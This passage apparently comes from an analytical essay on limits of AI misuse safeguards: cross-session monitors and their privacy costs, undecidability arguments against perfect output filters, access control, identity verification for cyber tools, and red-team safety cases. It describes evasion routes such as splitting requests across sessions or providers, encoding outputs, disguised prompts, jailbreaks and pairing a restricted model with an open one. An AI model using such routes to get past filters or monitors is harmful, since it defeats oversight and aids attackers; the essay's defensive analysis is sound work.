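Harmful conversations made up a much larger share of the test traffic than they would on a real service, though. The researchers mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A public service might have a million harmless accounts for each malicious one. The advantage could level off before that point or disappear, and a test at 100 to one isn't enough to tell which. The researchers also counted every attempt at an exercise as misuse, but many people who ask similar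 questions on a real service would be students or security professionals.

### What the provider has to keep

Anthropic identified the misuse in the 2025 espionage campaign by combining evidence from separate agent sessions, according to Brown and colleagues. Its published live filter, Constitutional Classifiers++, covers only the current conversation. Isak and Dressman describe it as a light model that reads each new message in the context of the conversation and refers suspicious cases to a heavier one. The filter can act before the user gets an answer, whereas an investigation across sessions and accounts may start after some of the attack has succeeded.

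Both kinds of memory require the provider to keep records. A provider that deletes each request right after answering it can still use a per-request cutoff, but it can't use any of the monitors that work across sessions. The retention period also limits how slow an attack the monitor can detect. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, an attacker who waits 31 days between requests never has more than one on record.

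How much the records reveal depends on the design. The 2025 monitor by Brown and colleagues has to keep the text of each user's most suspicious requests, and the 2026 monitor keeps suspicious text from many accounts together. Magnet can work with only a list of yes-or-no marks, which would take 25 bytes per account for 200 components. But a mark indicating that someone obtained part of a weapon is sensitive even without the conversation. Deleting the text protects users from snooping, but a user who wanted to contest a mark would need that text to show it was wrong.

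Mishra and colleagues designed a monitor to detect users piecing together another person's private details. It records what the model has disclosed about each person named in the conversation, including their employer, location, schedule and contact details. The monitor therefore builds the same profile it is meant to keep from the user, and the person profiled may never have used the service. The researchers suggest keeping only the highest-risk entries and letting old ones fade, which would reduce the exposure but also help a patient attacker.

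Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false positives as an ethical question. If staff reviewed each flag before the provider banned anyone, honest users would be protected from losing their accounts, but staff would still read their messages. With 100 harmless accounts flagged for each malicious one, staff would read the most suspicious-looking messages of 100 innocent people to find one attacker.

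## Whether judging outputs is an undecidable problem

Every monitor in the last section made mistakes, and better training might remove many of them. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that some mistakes would remain however good the classifier became, and they revised the argument for their 2024 position paper. They use "censorship" for any filtering of a model's inputs or outputs. Semantic censorship, which includes guardrails that estimate harm, blocks text because of what it means or would do, such as instructions for a crime. Syntactic censorship blocks text by its form alone, such as text containing a listed slur.

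The argument combines three claims: no algorithm can tell exactly which programs are harmful, no output filter can rule out a hidden code, and permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one. These claims have different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop, which is called the halting problem. If a perfect tester for this existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester would be wrong about that program, so no perfect tester can exist.

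In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a property of behaviour, such as deleting a user's files, and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that property. Suppose a program does a long calculation and then deletes the files. It deletes them only if the calculation finishes, so a filter that could always identify programs that delete files could also solve the halting problem.

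Watching a program run can show that it is harmful, but can't always show that it is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and the forbidden action never occurred, but that doesn't prove it never will.

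Glukhov and colleagues conclude that censoring text by its meaning is an undecidable problem, though they acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that they have shown undecidability only for programs. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) likewise argues from Rice's theorem that no content filter can determine in general whether an output breaks a semantic rule, but Rice's theorem is about programs.

Extending the result to ordinary text requires another premise. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that whether a message is harmful is undecidable if the recipient carries out any program a message can encode, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. No human reader can do this, and they caution that their result "is not a theorem about persuasion". Rice's theorem is therefore relevant to malware and to code that an AI agent writes, but it gives no reason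 to think that judging whether a paragraph about chemistry is harmful is an undecidable problem.

### Limits on length, time and memory

Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real models, because they have a maximum output length and run on computers with limited memory. If every answer has 100 words, each chosen from 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers. A list marking each one as permitted or forbidden would be a perfect filter, and it exists mathematically, although nobody could write it down. Amer and colleagues prove that if a rule is undecidable for texts of unlimited length, no single algorithm can produce the right list for every maximum length.

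A time limit makes the question decidable too. If a program may run for at most an hour, a guardrail can test it by running it for an hour in a sandbox, where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. His proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished early, the program would have time left to do this, and the checker would be wrong.

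Limited memory helps just as little. A program with only 300 bits of memory, enough for about 40 letters, can be in around 10⁹⁰ different states, and in the worst case, the time an always-correct checker needs grows in proportion to the number of states. Judging outputs is therefore not strictly undecidable on real computers, because they have limits, but perfect filtering would still take an impractical amount of computation.

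Stopping a harmful action as it happens can be much easier than predicting it. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor able to see and stop every action can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. This works for an agent that tries to delete files, but not for a chatbot if the harm comes from what a person does after reading the answer, because the monitor would have to judge the text before releasing it.

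### Filters that make mistakes

Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction. Amer and colleagues call a filter sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any text, they prove that an exact filter exists only if the rule it enforces is decidable. A sound filter always exists, because a filter that blocks everything is sound. If the rule is undecidable, every sound filter blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, but people may want few of them.

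Engineers already use filters that refuse doubtful cases. Pérez-Acle mentions eBPF, which runs small added programs inside the core of the Linux operating system and rejects any that it can't prove safe. He also tested a much cruder rule, which admits a simplified program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe program. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe programs with three internal states but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

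A provider could instead accept a known error rate. A filter can misjudge infinitely many texts and still be wrong very rarely, if the model hardly ever produces those texts. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that about 35,000 of them, or 1.6 percent, were unsafe. Running each program for 64 steps missed two of the unsafe ones, and running it for 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

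Misuse is adversarial, however, so random programs are a poor guide to it. Nor are the programs that defeat a filter necessarily enormous. For any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program of about the same length that it fails to certify. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss from attackers:

expected loss per use ≥ α · σ · λ,

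where α is the share of uses by attackers, σ is their chance of getting a forbidden output through, and λ is the least that such an output costs. If one use in a million is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $10 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, even if the filter is almost perfect on ordinary traffic.

This bound also holds for decidable rules, so it doesn't depend on undecidability. The risk depends on whether attackers can find the filter's mistakes, which Rice's theorem doesn't address. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers may be unable to find or exploit the undecidable cases reliably. They think attackers could reliably exploit codes and composition, so the arguments based on those matter more for misuse.

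*Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends continuous monitoring and updating on the basis of a related proof. The proof adapts Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to show that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt. It also applies to each updated set, which is fixed until the next update, but updating still helps because attackers need time to find the next weakness.

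### Everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a second result that would hold for real models with limited outputs, and this result, Theorem 2.5, concerns codes. Suppose Maria's friends must still keep her from learning the day of her surprise party, and one of them texts her, "It looks like rain." If Maria and that friend had agreed that rain means Sunday, the message reveals the day, but someone who reads only the message can't tell that it does.

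The theorem has three premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer if the user asks it to.
2. If a text is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the recipient knows how to reverse.
3. The filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

Suppose the filter permits some text a and forbids another text b. There is a reversible transformation that swaps a and b and leaves every other text unchanged. The model may have produced a by applying this swap to b, and the user may know the swap and so be able to recover b. The filter must therefore forbid a, which contradicts the assumption that it permits a. It follows that the filter must permit everything or nothing.

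The second premise forbids a transformed text if the recipient *knows* how to reverse it, but the proof forbids it if the recipient *may* know. The proof therefore needs a stronger premise, that a text is forbidden whenever the recipient might be able to decode it into a forbidden one. That is the right standard for a guarantee without exceptions, since nobody can prove that Maria and her friend have no code. But a prison that applied this standard to letters would have to stop all of them, and few people would deny that censors who read the letters instead are useful.

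The swap also gives the user nothing new, because someone who knows that a stands for b already has b. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits and so need a general code that works on an answer they haven't seen. General codes often produce text that looks very different from an ordinary answer. The user must also tell the model which code to use, unless they arranged it some other way, so a filter that reads both the request and the answer has more evidence. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

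### A probability for each possible code

A guardrail can avoid the all-or-nothing conclusion by estimating how likely it is that an answer is coded. Suppose that one answer in a million is a forbidden text in a code that the user can reverse. Of those coded answers, 90 percent look like random letters. So does one in 100,000 of the other answers, perhaps because some users are studying cryptography. If an answer looks like random letters, the odds that it is a coded forbidden text are

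10⁻⁶ × 0.9 / 10⁻⁵ = 0.09,

which is a probability of about 8 percent. With a cutoff of 5 percent, the guardrail refuses it. An answer that looks like ordinary prose has a probability of about one in ten million, so the guardrail allows it. The guardrail therefore permits some texts and refuses others, which is what Theorem 2.5 was supposed to rule out.

A probability cutoff accepts a small risk on every answer and relies heavily on the estimator. The estimate has to account for how common codes are, although the most successful ones leave no record. The estimator also has to recognise coded text, and a user can choose a code whose results read like ordinary prose. If coded answers look exactly like harmless ones, their appearance provides no evidence, and the probability stays at one in a million for all of them. Any cutoff then allows them all or refuses them all, but this applies only to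 texts that the estimator can't tell apart.

### Judging text by its form

A syntactic filter avoids the theorem in another way, because the second premise doesn't apply to it. A rule against a slur permits a coded version, since the coded version doesn't contain the word. Amer and colleagues note that a simple program can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, in a single pass through the text. But the filter enforces only that list, so it can let through misspelled slurs that are still insulting.

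Glukhov and colleagues propose a much stricter version, in which the model may answer only with templates that the provider has approved. An email assistant might have the template "[person] requests a meeting on [date]." The provider can check every template in advance, and an encoded forbidden answer would match one only by chance. Most harmless texts match no template either, so the assistant would be safer but much less useful.

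A long series of answers can carry hidden information even if every answer is an approved template. In principle, 390 answers chosen from 16 fixed replies could convey a 100-word text, according to the counting bound on leaked information. Glukhov and colleagues point out that two permitted replies are enough if the series can be long and the provider places few restrictions on requests. If the provider also limits requests to templates and the model always answers each one the same way, a lookup table can replace the model.

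### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues base their third claim on decomposition, in which a user obtains forbidden information in pieces. A filter may classify every answer correctly even though no single answer contains all of that information. This argument doesn't depend on the theory of computation. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help the filter, because the information it lacks is in other conversations or in the user's head.

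The argument requires both a user who knows how the parts fit together and a recipient that can combine them. The recipient may be a tool instead of a person, and Glukhov and colleagues note that a tool such as an email program may be unable to combine harmless instructions into a harmful act.

A provider that uses templates could in theory check every combination of answers before approving them. But with 1,000 templates, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five answers. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that such a check could require an unreasonable amount of computation. It would also miss any information the user got elsewhere.

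They didn't analyse "global" filters, which draw on several sources of information, but they expect composition to defeat these too. They write that spreading requests over separate conversations, accounts or companies' models "ensures impossibility of tracking and aggregating the global context". That is too strong for requests to a single provider, since Pramod and colleagues' monitors caught most decomposition attacks within a conversation and Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor connected some requests across accounts. The claim is much more plausible for requests to different companies that don't share records.

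Glukhov and colleagues also suggest that anyone who knew how to build a good global filter could replace it with a filter on single texts. This is true only if the single text contains the whole record. If a filter processes five requests as one long text, composition is no longer an obstacle, although the filter may still misclassify the text. A filter that processes only the fifth request can't recover the other four, however accurate it is.

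### The cost of telling prompts apart

If a perfect filter exists but would take too long to run, a provider would settle for a fast one that is usually right. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that even such a filter may be impossible for some models. In the paper's setting, a provider that doesn't trust its model puts a separate filter in front of it. The filter must run much faster than the model, and its designers can send the model test prompts but can't examine its internal workings.

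The result also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do, there are models that respond harmfully to prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones, because only the model has time to work out what the prompt asks for. Ball and colleagues extend the result to much more powerful filters, using weaker cryptographic assumptions, for cases where the model secretly cooperates with the attacker.

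Unlike Rice's theorem, this result applies to filters that are allowed to make mistakes. A filter that passes 99 percent of harmless prompts would also pass about 99 percent of disguised harmful ones, and making it stricter would block both kinds at about the same rate.

But Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist, and they admit that the models in their proofs may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real, as in 2016, when someone used a flaw that had seemed artificial to steal more than $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any model in use has the weakness. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out a filter that works for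 every possible model, but a particular model may still have a good one.

The result for output filters is stronger, since a filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but it is also weaker because Ball and colleagues choose the definition of harm along with the model, so that no efficient filter can identify the harmful outputs. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. An expert can recognise instructions for making a known poison much more easily, so the theorem gives less reason to doubt filters that look for them.

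Ball and colleagues also criticise the Scientist AI guardrail. Bengio and his co-authors accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it checks, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One answer is that a predictor without goals can't do everything an agent can, so a company might still want both. The hardness result gives a reason to doubt that a guardrail that is practical to run could do its Bayesian calculation exactly for every request. This doesn't contradict Proposition 4.5, which assumes that the calculation is exact.

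### Estimates for a cutoff or a budget

A per-request cutoff and a cumulative risk budget both need an estimate of harm for each request. Rice's theorem means no estimator can give 0 to every safe program and 1 to every harmful one. The budget's guarantee needs only estimates that are never too low, so a guardrail could assign 0 to programs it can prove safe and a cautious estimate to the rest. This would help the agent that reorganises a company's files in 50,000 calls. If a simple check proved 49,000 of the calls harmless, the other 1,000 would use only 0.001 of the 0.01 budget, at 0.000001 each.

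A cumulative risk budget can overstate the risk from possible codes by counting it again with every answer. Suppose that one user in a million shares a code with the model and would use it to complete one harmful plan. A per-request cutoff would allow all of an ordinary user's answers, but a budget that added 0.000001 for each answer would reach 0.01 after 10,000 answers. The chance that the user has a code would still be only about one in a million, and accurate step risks for the single plan would add up to about 0.000001 at most.

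With composition, as in the five-request example, either rule can catch the plan only if its estimates take account of the other parts.

Disguised prompts like those Ball and colleagues describe cause a different problem for the budget. Given unlimited time, someone reading the record could see that such a request was harmful, so its true step risk may be close to 1. The guardrail can't distinguish it from an ordinary request and might estimate its risk at 0.000001, which breaks the condition that no estimate is too low. The total could still be right on average if one in a million of the requests that look alike were harmful, because the guardrail would give them all the same estimate. But if the disguise worked, more people would use it. If the share rose to one in 1,000, the guardrail would record only a thousandth of the true risk, and every request would still pass the cutoff.

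## Treating misuse as a security problem

Glukhov and colleagues argue that researchers should borrow from computer security and stop treating output filtering as a machine-learning problem. Attackers switch to whatever disguise works, and security researchers are used to opponents who adapt.

### Average error and determined opponents

A classification problem assumes a fixed distribution of examples, and a classifier is scored by its average error on new examples from that distribution. Suppose a test uses 100 methods of disguising a request equally often, and a guardrail always catches 99 of them but never catches the other. Its catch rate on the test is 99 percent. But an attacker who tries one method after another will eventually find the one it misses, and from then on the guardrail catches none of that attacker's requests. If other attackers adopt the method, the overall catch rate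 falls towards zero, even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

A security engineer begins with a threat model, which states who the opponent is, what they know and can do, and what they must not achieve. The engineer then looks for a rule that holds against every opponent who fits that description. For example, a file server checks whether an account has permission to open the payroll and refuses if it doesn't, no matter how the user words the request or how sincere it sounds.

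Such a rule also prevents small risks from adding up, for the harms it covers. An account without permission can't open the payroll, even by repeating the request a thousand times or splitting it into parts. But the guarantee holds only against attacks the threat model includes. The server doesn't protect against a payroll clerk who sells the data or a thief who has the clerk's password.

Glukhov and colleagues also recommend Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. A permission check can meet this standard, unlike a guardrail that depends on attackers not knowing what it flags. The researchers admit it is unclear whether people who work on AI safety want guarantees or will settle for good test results.

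### Approved sentences with blanks

One of their proposals is the list of approved templates from the last section. To build it, a provider could group past requests to find the common types, then vet a template for each. A language model would choose the template that fits a new message, and ordinary software would fill in the blanks. The model that acts on the template may not need to see what the blanks contain.

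The guarantee is that someone has checked every sentence that gets out, but the blanks in those sentences can also carry information. A date with 365 possible values and an hour with 24 can together carry about 13 bits, whereas a "topic" that accepts any text could carry a whole forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also restrict what can fill the blanks when the output goes to a tool.

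A summary can omit the main point of a message even when the message fits a template. In one sample template for summarising email, the sender "provides an important update regarding" some topic. If a colleague writes that her father has died and asks someone to teach her Thursday class, the assistant can report an important update regarding her father, which leaves out both the death and the request. An assistant limited to pre-approved templates also couldn't explain a proof or repair a program, because nobody can approve those answers in advance.

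### Trusted and untrusted sources

The other proposal is access control, adapted from a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba. The designer assigns a level of trust to every user, model, tool and file, and the system enforces four rules:

1. A tool carries out instructions only from users and models at its own level or higher.
2. Users, models and tools may read files only at their own level or higher.
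3. They may change files only at their own level or lower.
4. Users and models may create files and tools only at their own level or lower.

Information can then flow only from more trusted sources to less trusted ones. Suppose Elena has an assistant that can use her calendar and make payments, and a stranger sends her an email with a hidden instruction to pay an invoice. Elena, her assistant and her tools are at the high level, and mail from strangers is at the low level. The assistant may not read the email. A second copy of the model, at the low level, may read it but can't make payments or change the calendar, so no wording of the email can cause a payment, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

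The rules also stop Elena's assistant from adding a stranger's genuine meeting proposal to her calendar. Glukhov and colleagues concede that access control alone is very restrictive, and they use templates to make exceptions. A template could let the low-level copy pass upward only a request for a meeting at a given date and time. A provider could instead let a classifier decide which messages to pass upward, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier again.

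These rules protect Elena from strangers, but they don't stop a user from getting dangerous knowledge out of the model, which is a problem of confidentiality. The Bell–LaPadula model of 1973 addresses this by reversing the direction of the rules, so that people may read only what is at or below their own clearance. This approach is awkward to apply to a language model, because training mixes harmless and dangerous knowledge in the same network. Under a strict rule, the whole model would have to be classified at the level of the most dangerous thing it had learned, and nobody with a lower clearance could use it. A provider can get around this by giving everyone else a different model or a more restricted version.

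### Checking people as well as requests

OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes work roughly this way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) observes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to patch them or someone who wants to exploit them, so the company began checking who was asking. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for researchers who look for ways to break into systems, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported.

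OpenAI tightened the restrictions with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The general release reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program that demonstrates an exploit (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). OpenAI gave a small group of testers the advanced functions first and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue.

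In November OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) lists extra identity and account-security requirements, and more frequent checks with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Trusted users in the February programme still may not steal data, spread malware or test systems without authorisation, and classifiers still check for suspicious activity.

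Verification helps because it can use evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from an employer, which is harder to fake than a statement in a prompt. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms, and a good identity check would have tested that claim. Checking people is still a kind of classification, however, and it makes errors. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for a certain exploit intends harm, and the check admits half of the honest applicants but only one in 20 of the malicious ones. About one in 100,000 of those admitted would intend harm, but the check would wrongly turn away half of the honest applicants.

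How much a check reveals depends on the evidence it requires. OpenAI can be fairly sure about the institutions it lists in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which include NATO's communications agency and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Individuals are harder to vet. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. A licence may establish someone's name, but it doesn't show their job or intentions.

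### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 shows why the same answer may be acceptable for one person and not for another. After a report that someone had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), said the report described researchers giving the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches.

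Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic had asked for her assessment, though she said it wasn't paying her.

The government's worry and her defence can both be reasonable, because a script that shows that a patch works may also show how an unpatched copy fails. The program's maintainers use the script to complete the repair, but someone who knows which companies haven't installed the patch could use it to start an attack. The text is identical in both cases, so to tell the two uses apart, the provider would need to know who is asking and which systems they are responsible for.

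The case is weaker evidence that Fable put anyone in danger. In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. If so, Fable gave almost no uplift to anyone who asked.

The government's order was also a very blunt identity rule. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell who was a foreign national. A rule about who may use a system can exclude far more people than intended if the provider doesn't know who its users are.

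### A second model

A provider can apply account rules only to requests that it receives and can connect to a person. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that an attacker may not need to send the provider anything harmful. They combined leading models, which refused harmful requests, with weaker open models, which often complied. They used the leading model for difficult but harmless work and the weaker one for the harmful part.

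One test had 300 tasks that asked for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus completed none of them and Llama 2 70B completed 2 percent. Together they completed 43 percent, with Opus writing ordinary secure code and Llama adding the flaw. When Llama did both steps itself, it completed about 3 percent. In the combined attempts, Opus was asked only for secure code, so even a complete record of requests to Anthropic from every account would have contained nothing harmful.

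The models are long out of date, and the researchers used GPT-4 to judge success. The size of the gain also depended on the weaker model. Mistral 7B completed 24 percent of the tasks alone and 50 percent with Opus, a smaller gain than Llama's. Better open models can make combinations more effective, but they also reduce the attacker's need for the restricted model.

### How much a head start is worth

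By late 2026, open models were close to restricted ones on some cybersecurity tests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals, in which models broke into simulated company networks. A version of GPT-6 Sol available only through Daybreak met about 81 percent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73 percent. On the harder of the two networks, the scores were 27 and 21 out of 31.

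The difference between the scores is a rough measure of what a restriction can prevent. If OpenAI blocked every attacker from its model and they used DeepSeek instead, their success rate on these tests would fall by only 8 percentage points overall, or 19 on the harder network. DeepSeek was also cheaper, at $2 to $3 per attempt compared with $17 to $46, so an attacker could afford more attempts.

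In another test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws that a security firm had planted in web applications, more than any of five commercial models (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). One of those five was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI considers much less capable than Astra. Results on planted flaws in simulated systems are also poor evidence of how well models find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, where Astra's advantage may be larger.

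If open models do catch up, a provider's restrictions only delay misuse. Suppose that, without restrictions, a provider's model would enable ten additional serious attacks a month compared with the best open model, and that open models catch up in six months. Perfect enforcement would prevent 60 attacks over that period. After that, reducing the provider's risk budget would not prevent any more.

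The delay is more valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. According to Fernholz, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel. Once users install patches for these flaws, attackers who later get an equally capable model can't exploit them. This is a good reason to give defenders access first, but it applies only to harms that a patch can prevent.

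### Sharing warnings between companies

Providers could try to close the gaps between their records by sharing information. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which could help them agree on which weaknesses are most urgent. But a jailbreak rating describes a method of attack, so companies couldn't use it to tell that the same person had sent four requests to one of them and a fifth to another.

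To detect that, the companies would have to share information about their users, though a single number could be enough. In the five-request example, if the first company had told the second that the user's series risk was already 0.0099, the second would have put the risk of the last request at 0.09 instead of 0.00001.

Sharing lists of flagged accounts also spreads mistakes. If a monitor flags 100 harmless accounts for each malicious one, and every company bans the people on a shared list, those 100 people lose access to every company's services. The attacker could still use an open model on a private computer, where no company monitors use.

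### Counting the attacker's effort

Classifiers can be worth having even if every determined attacker eventually gets past them, because they slow attackers down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure the delay. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a case that a model lacks dangerous abilities from a case that safeguards keep people from misusing those abilities. A company that rates its model as critically capable can no longer rely on the case that it lacks dangerous abilities.

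The safeguards in the example include training the model to refuse, identity checks, classifiers on requests and answers, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily updates to fix them. The developer pays a red team to attack the system and measures how long the team takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The testers may send any input in any order, so they can succeed by splitting a request into parts. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one, as measured in a separate test.

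An "uplift model" then compares this time with the time the AI saves. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, and half of those still trying give up each month. The attack takes ten months without AI, four with an unprotected AI system, and seven with a protected one, because evading the safeguards adds three months.

| Situation | Months needed | Successful attacks a year |
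|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0.10 |
| AI without safeguards | 4 | 6.25 |
| AI with safeguards | 7 | 0.78 |

The safeguards cut extra attacks by 89 percent, from 6.15 to 0.68 a year, even though everyone who persists for seven months succeeds. If evading the safeguards took six months or more, the AI system would save attackers no time.

This argument includes a specified opponent, who may adapt, and a limit on the harm the developer will accept, so it answers part of the security objection without requiring a perfect filter. The red team keeps working after release and looks for new attack methods where real attackers would, including on black markets. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access in time, and Clymer and colleagues use one month as an example of that period.

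The argument also depends on many assumptions. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, which excludes the state-sponsored group in the espionage campaign. The red team must be more skilled than these novices, and the test requests must represent what they would ask. Someone who published a reliable jailbreak could eliminate the three months for everyone at once, so the developer must also estimate how much harm could occur before fixing it. If an open model enables the attack in five months, attackers will use that model instead, so no safeguard on the restricted model can raise the time above five months.

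Refusals and account bans can reinforce each other. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an account loses access after five refusals in a row, and each attempt is independent. An attacker would lose the account without getting a single answer 64 percent of the time with Astra, but only 7 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from refusals, so the benefit could be much smaller.

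Willison objected to this kind of score in 2025, when safeguards for an earlier Claude model stopped 89 percent of prompt injections in a test. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he wrote. He is right about an agent with access to someone's bank account, where one successful attack may be enough to cause harm and access control could prevent it. The objection is weaker for a long project that needs many answers, because the delays add up.

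OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and its monitors use more context for those users. In effect, an account's history lowers the cutoff for its next request.

### What honest users give up

Honest users bear much of the burden of safeguards against misuse. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open ones, including Chinese ones. When they leave, the provider loses their business and can no longer notice misuse among them.

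Justicz's experience shows the trade-off in choosing whom to trust. He used Daybreak Blue to find a severe vulnerability that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, and reported it to the software's maintainers. Security is his hobby, so a check that required a job in the field might have excluded him and left the flaw open for longer. But the check that admitted him could also have admitted someone who would have sold the flaw. He told TechCrunch that OpenAI seemed to have since made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities, which would make it less useful to attackers who pass the check, but also to people like him.

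Large organisations will usually find it easier to prove who they are. A social media post embedded in Mediafax's article summarises a study of 13 big American firms that had early access to Claude Mythos. According to the post, they disclosed about 40 percent more software flaws than expected from a comparison group of 26 large firms outside China. The post is a weak source, and Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have differed in other ways. But if the figure is roughly right, companies without access were at a real disadvantage in securing their products.

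The provider that makes these choices also has a commercial interest in them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells access to trusted customers has a reason to trust the ones who pay well. Employees of its rivals might also fairly ask who reviews a decision to deny them access.

Verified access also makes monitoring more intrusive, because it attaches a legal name to the record of requests. A security researcher's requests may describe unpatched flaws in a client's systems, so the record would be valuable to a thief. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers keep their usage out of model training, according to The Vanguard USA, but this doesn't exempt them from misuse monitoring. Researchers and attackers can both avoid training and monitoring by running an open model privately.
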